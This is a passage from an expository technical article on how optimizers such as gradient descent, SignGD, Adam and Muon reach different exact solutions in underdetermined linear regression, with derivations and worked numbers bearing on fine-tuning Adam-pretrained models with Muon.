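# Linear regression as a toy model of implicit bias and fine-tuning sensitivity, and what it can show about large networks

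## Background: regression with many solutions, optimizers and fine-tuning

Linear regression predicts an output by multiplying the inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adding the results. In the textbook case, there are more data points than weights, no setting of the weights fits every point, and the method finds the setting with the smallest overall error. In underdetermined regression, the weights outnumber the constraints that the data impose, so infinitely many settings fit the data exactly. When the weights are trained step by step, the solution they reach depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns an error into a change of the weights. Implicit bias is an optimizer's tendency to reach one particular solution among the many that fit, without an explicit penalty that favours it.

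Neural networks, too, usually have many weight settings that do about equally well on their training data, so underdetermined regression can serve as a simple model of them. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) uses it to study how a network trained with Adam, the usual optimizer, may respond badly to further training with Muon, a newer one. Related linear models bear on the wider question of why further training so easily damages a trained network.

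### A line of solutions

Let the input $x$ be a list of $n$ numbers, the target $y$ a list of $m$ numbers, and $W$ a matrix of weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The weights fit the example when $Wx = y$. This gives $m$ equations in $mn$ unknowns, so there are more unknowns than equations when $n$ is larger than 1.

The smallest interesting case has one output and two weights. Take $x = (2, 1)$ and $y = 3$. The weights fit when

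$$2w_1 + w_2 = 3.$$

The pair $(1, 1)$ works, and so do $(1.5, 0)$, $(0, 3)$, $(1.2, 0.6)$ and $(100, -197)$. All the solutions lie on one straight line in the plane of weights, and adding any multiple of $(1, -2)$ to a solution gives another. In general, adding to $W$ any matrix $N$ with $Nx = 0$ leaves the prediction for $x$ unchanged. The choice of solution does affect predictions for other inputs: on $(0, 1)$, the five pairs above give 1, 0, 3, 0.6 and −197.

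Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Qu and colleagues use half the squared error, and its gradient (the matrix of slopes of the loss, one for each weight) has a simple form:

$$L(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|Wx - y\|_2^2, \qquad G = (Wx - y)\,x^\top.$$

The slope for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is the error in output $i$ times input $j$. In the example, starting from $W = (0, 0)$, the error is −3 and the gradient is $(-6, -3)$. Both weights should therefore increase, but the optimizers increase them in different proportions.

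### Measuring the size of a matrix

A norm measures the size of a matrix with a single number, and the order of matrices by size can depend on the norm. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the Euclidean length of the matrix written out as one long vector. The max-norm $\|A\|_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of any entry. The spectral norm $\|A\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

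The spectral norm is easiest to understand through the singular value decomposition, $A = U\Sigma V^\top$. It splits the action of a matrix into stretches along perpendicular directions, with $V$ holding the input directions, $U$ the matching output directions, and $\Sigma$ the stretch factors, called singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. Dividing one squared norm by the other gives the stable rank,

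$$\operatorname{srank}(A) = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which is 1 when a single direction carries everything and rises towards the full number of directions as the singular values become equal.

Take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its max-norm is 5 and its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 25} = 7.07$. The eigenvalues of $A^\top A$ are 45 and 5. The singular values are their square roots, 6.71 and 2.24, so the spectral norm is 6.71. The stable rank is $50/45 = 1.11$ out of a possible 2, which shows that one direction dominates.

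### The update rules

Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, subtracts a multiple of the gradient at each step $t$:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t G_t.$$

The positive number $\eta_t$ is the step size, or learning rate. In the two-weight example, the first step from zero goes along $(2, 1)$ because the slope for the first weight is twice the slope for the second.

SignGD keeps the sign of each entry of the gradient and discards its magnitude:

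$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \operatorname{sign}(G_t).$$

Every weight with a nonzero slope now moves by the same amount, and the first move goes along $(1, 1)$.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. With all operations entry by entry,

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(G_t - M_{t-1}), \qquad V_t = V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(G_t^2 - V_{t-1}),$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t} + \epsilon}.$$

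The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, which make the averages cover roughly the last ten and the last thousand gradients. Adam scales down the steps for weights whose gradients are usually large and scales them up for weights whose gradients are small. AdamW, the variant now in general use, also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay).

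Adam reduces to SignGD if we set $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$, so that neither average includes past gradients, and ignore $\epsilon$. Then $M_t$ is the current gradient $G_t$, $V_t$ is its square, and the ratio $G_t/\sqrt{G_t^2}$ is the sign of $G_t$. Past gradients do matter in practice, though. If the gradient for some weight flips sign from step to step, Adam's first average nearly cancels while the second stays large, so the weight hardly moves, whereas SignGD moves it back and forth by the full step size. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) set out this reduction in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* and describe the exact role of the averages as "perhaps still an open problem". Qu and colleagues use SignGD as a proxy for Adam because Adam's second average makes direct analysis hard.

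Muon treats the weights as a matrix, where Adam treats them as a list of separate numbers. It accumulates gradients into a momentum matrix and then replaces that matrix by its nearest orthogonal factor:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad O_t \approx UV^\top \ \text{ where } M_t = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,O_t.$$

The replacement keeps the directions in $U$ and $V$ and sets the singular values to 1, so a direction with a small singular value in the momentum gets as large a step as one with a large singular value. Muon approximates this with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications and is faster than computing a singular value decomposition at every step. The iteration repeatedly passes each singular value $\sigma$ through the polynomial $3.4445\sigma - 4.7750\sigma^3 + 2.0315\sigma^5$. Over the usual five rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes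 1.19, 0.90, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.77, so the result stays near 1 but doesn't converge to it. Idealized Muon, the version in the linear theory, orthogonalizes exactly and has no momentum.

The version of Muon in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, adds weight decay, optional Nesterov momentum (a look-ahead form of momentum) and a rescaling of the step according to the shape of the matrix. It accepts only two-dimensional weight matrices. Its documentation recommends AdamW or another standard method for biases and for embeddings, the tables that turn words into vectors, so some of a "Muon-pretrained" model's parameters are trained with a different optimizer, such as AdamW.

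### Steepest descent under a norm

The rules look unrelated, but (leaving out Adam's averages and Muon's momentum) they answer the same question with different norms. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the loss changes by about $\langle G, \Delta\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. Which change lowers the loss fastest for its size? Bernstein and Newhouse define the steepest-descent step as the minimizer of

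$$\langle G, \Delta\rangle + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts against the step. The solution points opposite to the matrix $T$ of norm 1 that has the largest product $\langle G, T\rangle$ with the gradient. Its length is that largest product divided by $\lambda$.

If the Frobenius norm measures size, the best $T$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and steepest descent is gradient descent. The max-norm limits each entry separately to a size of at most 1, so the best $T$ is $\operatorname{sign}(G)$. The spectral norm limits each singular value in the same way, and the best $T$ is $UV^\top$. Bernstein and Newhouse proved this last case for Shampoo, an older optimizer whose step reduces to $UV^\top$ when its accumulated history is switched off. Idealized Muon takes the same step.

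Suppose the matrix $A$ from above is the gradient. For each norm, the table shows the unit step $T$ and the size of that step under every norm.

| Optimizer | Unit step for gradient $A$ | Frobenius | Max-norm | Spectral | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0 \\ 0.57 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| SignGD | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1.73 | 1 | 1.62 | 1.15 |
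| Idealized Muon | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.89 & -0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1.41 | 0.89 | 1 | 2 |

Muon's step has a stable rank of 2, the maximum possible here, while the gradient's is 1.11. The step also increases the upper-right weight, even though the slope for that weight is zero, because $T$ has a negative entry there and the update subtracts $T$.

An optimizer's native norm is the norm in which it takes steepest-descent steps. This is the max-norm for SignGD and the spectral norm for Muon. Both optimizers use the direction of the steepest-descent step but not its length, so their steps do not shrink as the error shrinks unless the learning rate does. The native norm describes a single step, but Qu and colleagues prove that for regression with one example it also helps to identify the solution reached after many steps.

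### Pretraining, fine-tuning and forgetting

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specialised collection, such as worked mathematics problems or programming exercises.

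In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \tilde\alpha BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\tilde\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $r$ is small, often 8. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA of rank 8 adjusts 65,536. $B$ normally starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

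Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 15 candidates, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 15.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on something new. Qu and colleagues measure it by fine-tuning a model on mathematics and then testing its commonsense reasoning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model's loss on text like the pretraining data with its loss on the new task, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning little.

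### Changing optimizers between the stages

Most openly available models were pretrained with Adam or a close relative, and common fine-tuning software still defaults to it (*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Muon is now also used in very large pretraining runs, and Qu and colleagues list Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, and GLM-4.5 as examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of another large language model because it gave faster convergence and better stability, with AdamW kept for the embeddings and a few other parts. That model's successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), was trained with Muon applied separately to each attention head (one of the parallel units that a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, uses to relate tokens to one another).

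Muon is also attractive for fine-tuning because it stores one running matrix per weight matrix, where Adam stores two. But using it on an existing open model usually means switching optimizers. Qu and colleagues use the term "optimizer mismatch" for both fine-tuning with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining and the loss of performance they attribute to the switch. That attribution is open to dispute. *Muon$^p$* (2026), which proposes a modified Muon, accepts that a mismatch can do harm but finds that Muon does worse than Adam in fine-tuning even on a Muon-pretrained model. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports no penalty for Muon in validation loss. So switching can hurt, but it is unclear when and by what mechanism.

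Experiments on transformers can show a gap in performance without isolating its cause. A training run combines many layers, random batches of data, momentum, weight decay and a tuned learning rate, and any of these could interact with the change of optimizer. Even in a simplified model with a single weight matrix, Li and colleagues prove their result only for the first update, because the weights after many steps depend on the whole course of training. Regression on one example is simple enough to follow from the first step to the last. Its gradient has a fixed form and all its solutions are known, so we can work out on paper where each optimizer ends up. We can also model fine-tuning by starting from weights that already fit one example and training them on a second.

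Such a calculation can provide a candidate mechanism. In *Muon as a Residual Connection*, Huang (2026) studies Muon in two-layer linear networks and says that the results demonstrate one possible mechanism but leave open when it operates in modern nonlinear networks. The same caution applies to regression with one example. To permit an exact answer, it replaces Adam with SignGD, Newton–Schulz with exact orthogonalization, and a whole network with one matrix, and a transformer might behave differently in any of these respects.

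## Which solution each optimizer reaches from one example

Trained on a single example, SignGD and idealized Muon both fit it exactly in the limit, but with different weights.

### What implicit bias means

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all weight matrices that fit the data exactly. Training from a starting point $W_0$ produces a sequence $W_1, W_2, \dots$, and if the loss falls to zero and the sequence converges, its limit $W_\infty$ is one member of $\mathcal{G}$. A result about implicit bias identifies that member, often in the form

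$$W_\infty = \underset{W \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; R(W),$$

where $R$ is a norm or another measure of size that appears nowhere in the loss. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, asked for which optimizers such a description exists and whether it holds independently of settings such as step size and momentum.

Explicit regularization adds $R$ to the loss. Ridge regression minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}\|Wx-y\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|_F^2$, and its solution for a single example is $yx^\top/(\|x\|_2^2+\lambda)$. For $x = (3, 1)$, $y = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the weights are $(1.09, 0.36)$ and the prediction is 3.64, so the penalty makes the weights smaller but leaves an error. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches $(1.2, 0.4)$, which fits exactly. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same point without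 a penalty, because every step it takes is along $x$. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) draws the same contrast with ridge regression.

Implicit bias is also separate from speed. The only minimizer of the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|_F^2$ is the zero matrix, so every optimizer that converges to a minimizer ends there, and the choice of optimizer can affect only how long training takes. Gonon, Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics*, show that the effect on time can be large. To reduce this loss to $\varepsilon$, exact Muon with a constant step size needs at best on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ steps, while gradient descent needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In underdetermined regression, the optimizer can also affect which solution training reaches. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions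 And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have paid much less attention to the optimizer's effect on the solution in neural networks than to its effect on speed.

### Gradient descent stays in the span of the input

For one example, the gradient is $rx^\top$, where $r = Wx - y$ is the current error. Each row of this matrix is a multiple of $x^\top$. Gradient descent starts at zero and only ever subtracts matrices of this kind, so after any number of steps

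$$W_t = a_t x^\top$$

for some list $a_t$ of $m$ numbers, one per output. The rows never leave the span of $x$, which is the set of all its multiples.

Only one matrix of this form fits the example. Setting $ax^\top x = y$ gives $a = y/\|x\|_2^2$, and therefore

$$W_F = \frac{yx^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}.$$

Gradient descent converges to a solution that fits the example if its step size is small enough. Each step multiplies the error $r_t$ by $1 - \eta\|x\|_2^2$, so the error shrinks by a fixed factor per step for any constant step size $\eta$ between 0 and $2/\|x\|_2^2$.

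To see that $W_F$ has the least Frobenius norm of all solutions, write any other solution as $W_F + N$ with $Nx = 0$. The sum of the products of matching entries is

$$\langle W_F, N\rangle = \frac{y^\top N x}{\|x\|_2^2} = 0,$$

so the two matrices are perpendicular, and Pythagoras' theorem gives $\|W_F + N\|_F^2 = \|W_F\|_F^2 + \|N\|_F^2$. Any nonzero $N$ makes the solution larger.

The solution gradient descent reaches depends on its starting weights $W_0$, because it cannot change the part of $W_0$ that acts on inputs perpendicular to $x$. It ends at the solution closest to $W_0$ in Frobenius norm. With $x = (3,1)$ and $y = 4$, the starting weights $(1, -3)$ predict 0, just as $(0,0)$ does, but training from them ends at $(2.2, -2.6)$ instead of $(1.2, 0.4)$. Step size and momentum don't have this effect. Gunasekar and colleagues note that momentum steps from zero also stay in the span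 of $x$, so any such run that fits the data ends at the same solution. The argument also holds for several examples, because the rows of the gradient then lie in the span of all the inputs. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) gives the corresponding least-norm matrix for several outputs.

*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* notes that the uniqueness of the solution within the span does not depend on gradient descent. Any optimizer that keeps the rows in the span of $x$ and fits the example must end at $W_F$. This also determines Muon's endpoint.

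### A lemma on shrinking steps

Unlike gradient descent, SignGD and idealized Muon need step sizes that shrink, because their steps do not shorten as the error does. Qu and colleagues handle both optimizers with one lemma about a single number $d$, the remaining distance to the target with its sign. Each step moves it towards zero by $\eta_t$:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta_t \operatorname{sign}(d_t).$$

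By the lemma, $d_t$ converges to zero from any starting value if the step sizes are positive, tend to zero and have an infinite sum. The sequence $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \dots$ meets all three conditions.

If the steps do not tend to zero, the number can keep overshooting 0 forever. With a constant step of 0.3 and a start at 1, the values are 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, −0.2 and so on. Gonon and colleagues show that exact Muon with a constant step size ends in such a two-point cycle on the simple quadratic loss for almost every starting point, and they note that the steps in Muon's standard implementation don't tend to zero. If the sum of the steps is finite, the number may never reach 0. Steps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to only 0.2, which isn't enough to get from 1 to 0.

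For the proof, let $r_t = |d_t|$. If $d_t$ is zero, it stays there. Otherwise the new distance is $r_{t+1} = |r_t - \eta_t|$, whether or not the step overshoots, and this is never more than the larger of $r_t$ and $\eta_t$. Now pick any small $\varepsilon > 0$. From some time $T$ onwards every step is shorter than $\varepsilon$. Suppose the distance stayed at $\varepsilon$ or above from then on. No step could overshoot, so each would reduce the distance by its full length:

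$$r_t = r_T - \sum_{k=T}^{t-1}\eta_k.$$

The sum grows without limit, so the distance would eventually be negative, which is impossible. The distance must therefore fall below $\varepsilon$ at some point, and it stays below after that because $r_t$ and $\eta_t$ are both smaller than $\varepsilon$. This holds for every $\varepsilon$, so the distance tends to zero.

### SignGD reaches the least max-norm

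Theorem 3.1 of Qu and colleagues concerns SignGD from $W_0 = 0$ with step sizes that satisfy the lemma and an input $x$ that is not zero. It states that the weights converge to

$$W_S = \frac{y \operatorname{sign}(x)^\top}{\|x\|_1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, and that no other solution has a smaller max-norm.

Each entry of the gradient is a product $r_i x_j$, and the sign of a product is the product of the signs. Hence

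$$\operatorname{sign}(rx^\top) = \operatorname{sign}(r)\operatorname{sign}(x)^\top.$$

The weights start at zero and every step adds a multiple of $\operatorname{sign}(x)^\top$ to each row, so $W_t = w_t \operatorname{sign}(x)^\top$ for some vector $w_t$. Each row is therefore always a multiple of $\operatorname{sign}(x)^\top$, whereas under gradient descent it is a multiple of $x^\top$.

The predictions are now $W_t x = w_t\|x\|_1$, since $\operatorname{sign}(x)^\top x$ adds up the absolute values. Output $i$ is correct when $(w_t)_i$ equals $y_i/\|x\|_1$. Let $(d_t)_i$ be the difference between the two. It has the same sign as the error in output $i$, so the update becomes

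$$(d_{t+1})_i = (d_t)_i - \eta_t \operatorname{sign}\big((d_t)_i\big).$$

This is the recurrence in the lemma, once for each output. Each difference tends to zero, and $W_t$ tends to $W_S$.

The claim about the norm rests on a lower limit that applies to every solution. If $Wx = y$, then for each row

$$|y_i| = \Big|\sum_j W_{ij}x_j\Big| \le \max_j |W_{ij}| \cdot \|x\|_1 \le \|W\|_{\max}\|x\|_1.$$

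The output with the largest absolute value, $\|y\|_\infty$, gives the bound $\|W\|_{\max} \ge \|y\|_\infty/\|x\|_1$. The entries in row $i$ of $W_S$ have size $|y_i|/\|x\|_1$ (or zero where the input is zero), so the largest equals this bound. When the entries of a row are limited in size, its prediction is largest if every weight is at the limit and has the sign of its input.

### Idealized Muon reaches the least spectral norm

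Theorem 3.2 covers idealized Muon under the same conditions on the start and the step sizes. The weights converge to

$$W_M = \frac{yx^\top}{\|x\|_2^2},$$

and no solution has a smaller spectral norm.

The gradient $rx^\top$ has rank one, meaning that it has a single nonzero singular value, $\|r\|_2\|x\|_2$. Orthogonalizing it sets this value to 1:

$$\operatorname{ortho}(rx^\top) = \frac{r}{\|r\|_2}\cdot\frac{x^\top}{\|x\|_2}.$$

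At the start, the error is $-y$, so the first step is a multiple of $yx^\top$. Suppose that after $t$ steps the weights are still a multiple of it, $W_t = \alpha_t\, yx^\top/\|x\|_2^2$. Then the prediction is $\alpha_t y$ and the error is $(\alpha_t - 1)y$, which points along $y$ or against it. The next step is again a multiple of $yx^\top$, and the whole process reduces to a single number:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t - \eta_t\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|y\|_2}\operatorname{sign}(\alpha_t - 1).$$

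The constant factor $\|x\|_2/\|y\|_2$ doesn't affect the conditions on the step sizes, so the lemma applies to $\alpha_t - 1$. Hence $\alpha_t$ tends to 1 and $W_t$ to $W_M$. (If $y = 0$, the starting weights already fit and nothing moves.)

The spectral norm of a matrix is at least the factor by which the matrix stretches $x$. For every solution,

$$\|W\|_2 \ge \frac{\|Wx\|_2}{\|x\|_2} = \frac{\|y\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

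The single nonzero singular value of $W_M$ is $\|y\|_2\|x\|_2/\|x\|_2^2$, which equals this lower limit.

### The two solutions in numbers

In the earlier example, $x = (3, 1)$ and $y = 4$, so $\|x\|_1 = 4$ and $\|x\|_2^2 = 10$. SignGD therefore ends at $4\,(1,1)/4 = (1, 1)$ and idealized Muon at $4\,(3,1)/10 = (1.2, 0.4)$. Both solutions predict $4$ for $x$, but for the input $(0, 1)$, SignGD's predicts $1$ and Muon's predicts $0.4$.

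For a matrix with one row, the spectral norm is the ordinary length of the row. The weights $(1,1)$ have a max-norm of 1 and a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. The weights $(1.2, 0.4)$ have a max-norm of 1.2 and a spectral norm of $\sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.265$. Each optimizer reaches the solution that is smaller in its own native norm.

The table shows the first six steps. SignGD and Muon use a step size of $0.6/k$ at step $k$, and gradient descent uses a constant step size of 0.05.

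| Step | SignGD | Idealized Muon | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.60) | (0.57, 0.19) | (0.60, 0.20) |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.90) | (0.85, 0.28) | (0.90, 0.30) |
| 3 | (1.10, 1.10) | (1.04, 0.35) | (1.05, 0.35) |
| 4 | (0.95, 0.95) | (1.19, 0.40) | (1.13, 0.38) |
| 5 | (1.07, 1.07) | (1.30, 0.43) | (1.16, 0.39) |
| 6 | (0.97, 0.97) | (1.20, 0.40) | (1.18, 0.39) |
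| Limit | (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.4) | (1.2, 0.4) |

SignGD and Muon overshoot and come back by smaller and smaller amounts, while gradient descent halves the remaining distance at each step.

Qu and colleagues also ran the real Adam and the real Muon on a small regression problem, but they do not state its size or the learning rates. Both optimizers brought the loss close to zero. Adam reached the solution with the smallest max norm, and Muon reached the one with the smallest spectral norm. This agreement is only weak evidence that SignGD and exact orthogonalization are good stand-ins for Adam and Muon, because a short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows that with one example the real optimizers could hardly have reached any other solutions.

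If we ignore Adam's tiny constant $\epsilon$, its steps have the same form as SignGD's, even with all the running averages switched on. Every gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ contains the factor $x_j$, so Adam's average of the gradients also contains $x_j$, and the square root of its average of the squared gradients contains $|x_j|$. The ratio of the two is $\operatorname{sign}(x_j)$ times a number that depends only on the row. Each step therefore adds a multiple of $\operatorname{sign}(x)^\top$ to each row, and the only matrix of that form that fits the example is $W_S$.

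Much the same holds for Muon. Its momentum is a weighted sum of past gradients, which are all multiples of $yx^\top$ when the weights start at zero, so the momentum also has rank one. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) describes the practical algorithm, which divides the momentum by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant ($10^{-7}$ by default) and then applies five Newton–Schulz rounds. The division brings the only nonzero singular value to about 1, and the five rounds change it to 0.70. The step is therefore 30 per cent shorter than with exact orthogonalization, but its direction is the same. Any run that fits the example must then end at $W_M$.

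These details can change the implicit bias in linear classification. Wu and colleagues study separable data, where some linear rule classifies every training example correctly. The weights then grow without limit as the loss falls, and implicit bias concerns the direction in which they grow. Idealized Muon maximizes the margin (how clearly the worst-classified example falls on the correct side) relative to the spectral norm of the weights. Wu and colleagues prove that practical Muon with a small enough constant step size instead maximizes it relative to the Frobenius norm, as gradient descent does. This happens because practical Muon adds a constant to the denominator when it normalizes the gradient. Once the gradient is far smaller than that added constant, the denominator is nearly fixed, so the update becomes proportional to the gradient.

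### What one example can distinguish

The calculations that follow are derivations made here from the formulas above, not results of Qu and colleagues, except where a source is named.

There is already a hint of the main limitation in the table, where idealized Muon and gradient descent have the same limit, $W_M = W_F$. Orthogonalization is meant to even out the gradient's singular values, but a rank-one gradient has only one nonzero singular value, so the step is the gradient scaled to length 1. For one example, idealized Muon is therefore gradient descent with a different step length. As before, it reaches the solution of least Frobenius norm because the rows of its weight matrix never leave the span of $x$.

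In the one-example model, a comparison between SignGD and Muon is equally a comparison between SignGD and plain gradient descent, because nothing in the model depends on the feature that sets Muon apart. If the model captured why Muon does badly on Adam-pretrained networks, gradient descent should do badly on them for the same reason.

A single example can lead gradient descent and Muon to different solutions if its gradient has rank above one. Wu and colleagues use a single classification example whose input is the matrix $A = \operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$. In the regression counterpart, $W$ has four free weights and must satisfy $2W_{11} + W_{22} = 1$. The gradient is the error times $A$, so its two singular values are in the ratio 2 to 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent keeps this ratio and ends at $\operatorname{diag}(0.4, 0.2)$, while idealized Muon makes the singular values equal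 and ends at $\operatorname{diag}(0.33, 0.33)$. Muon's solution has the smaller spectral norm (0.33 against 0.4), and gradient descent's has the smaller Frobenius norm (0.45 against 0.47). In the model of Qu and colleagues, the input is a vector, so it takes at least two examples for the solutions to differ. Li and colleagues find that with many stored facts the two optimizers differ after one step from zero. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, a paper written almost entirely by an AI system, report that with several measurements gradient descent does not reproduce Muon even when its steps have the same norm.

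Qu and colleagues report that the weights of Adam-trained and Muon-trained transformers differ in stable rank. The one-example model cannot produce this difference from a zero start, whatever the values of $x$ and $y$. As they note, both of its solutions have rank one, so both have a stable rank of 1.

One might expect that a small spectral norm at least pushes towards a high stable rank, since it limits the largest singular value and leaves the others free to rise. A case with two outputs shows why this doesn't happen. Keep $x = (3,1)$ and let $y = (4, 2)$. The smallest possible spectral norm is $\sqrt{20}/\sqrt{10} = 1.414$. Both of these matrices have it, and both fit:

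$$W_M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W_M$ has singular values 1.414 and 0, which give it a stable rank of 1. Both singular values of $W'$ are 1.414, so its stable rank is 2, the highest possible for a matrix of this size. The two matrices make the same prediction for $x$, but for the perpendicular input $(1, -3)$, $W_M$ predicts $(0, 0)$ and $W'$ predicts $(2, -4)$. We can raise the second singular value from 0 to 1.414 without changing the first, so there is a family of solutions between $W_M$ and $W'$ with the same spectral norm.

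The least spectral norm therefore doesn't identify Muon's endpoint when there are several outputs. Theorem 3.2 is correct, but the formula for the limit is more specific than the statement about the norm because it also reflects the span. Among the solutions with the least spectral norm, Muon reaches the one whose rows are multiples of $x$, which also has the lowest stable rank.

Taking steepest-descent steps in the spectral norm does not by itself determine the endpoint. Bernstein and Newhouse prove that $UV^\top$ is the unique steepest-descent step, up to its length, only if the gradient has full rank. When the gradient has rank one, as here, we can add a component that acts only on inputs perpendicular to $x$ without raising the step's spectral norm or slowing the first-order fall in the loss. An optimizer that always added the largest such component in the same proportion would also be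 performing steepest descent under the spectral norm, but in this example it would end at $W'$. Idealized Muon ends at $W_M$ because it takes no step in the direction with zero gradient. The same is true of the Newton–Schulz iteration, because its polynomial maps a singular value of zero to zero.

Similarly, the least max-norm doesn't single out SignGD's endpoint when the outputs differ in size. For $y = (4, 2)$, SignGD reaches a matrix with the rows $(1, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, whose max-norm is 1. The matrix with the rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ also fits and has the same max-norm, because the row for the smaller output can vary without any entry exceeding 1 in size. In both theorems, the endpoint has the least native norm, but other solutions can share that norm. With more than one example, the endpoint may not even have the least norm, as Gunasekar and colleagues found for steepest descent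 under a different norm.

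## What changes with more data, small batches and other step sizes

With one example, all gradients are multiples of one another, and both endpoints follow from that. A second example adds a second direction, and the gradient combines the two in proportions that change during training.

For regression with one output, let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $N$ inputs, $y$ the list of $N$ targets and $w$ the column of weights. The weights fit every target when $Xw = y$, and the gradient of half the summed squared error is $X^\top(Xw - y)$.

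### When adaptive methods keep the sign solution

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, studied Adam together with AdaGrad and RMSProp, two older methods that also divide each weight's step by a measure of its past gradients. Let $s = \operatorname{sign}(X^\top y)$. By their Lemma 3.1, all three methods converge from zero to a multiple of $s$ if some number $c$ satisfies

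$$X s = c\,y.$$

In other words, using $s$ as the weights must give predictions proportional to the targets. If the weights are $\lambda s$, the errors are $(\lambda c - 1)y$, so every gradient is a multiple of $X^\top y$. Each step is then a multiple of $s$, as in the earlier argument for Adam on one example, and the only multiple of $s$ that fits the data is $s/c$.

A dataset with one example always meets the condition if $y$ is nonzero. In that case $s = \operatorname{sign}(y)\operatorname{sign}(x)$, the weights $s$ predict $\operatorname{sign}(y)\|x\|_1$, and $c = \|x\|_1/|y|$. SignGD ends at the solution $W_S = s/c$.

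With two examples, $Xs$ is usually not a multiple of $y$. For example, suppose the inputs are $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,2,0)$, with targets 1 and 10. Then $X^\top y = (11, 21, 1)$, so $s = (1,1,1)$. This predicts 3 for both inputs, and $(3,3)$ is not a multiple of $(1,10)$. For fixed inputs, $s$ can take only finitely many values, and each value works only for targets on a single line. With one example, that line contains every possible target. With two, the possible targets fill a plane, and finitely many lines cover almost none of it.

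### Which solution predicts better

Wilson and colleagues used the lemma to build a classification problem on which the sign solution predicts badly. Each label is $+1$ or $-1$, and the method fits the labels by least squares. The first feature of every example equals its label, and the next two always equal 1. Each example labeled $+1$ also has one feature that no other example shares, and each example labeled $-1$ has five. Only the first feature helps predict the labels of new examples.

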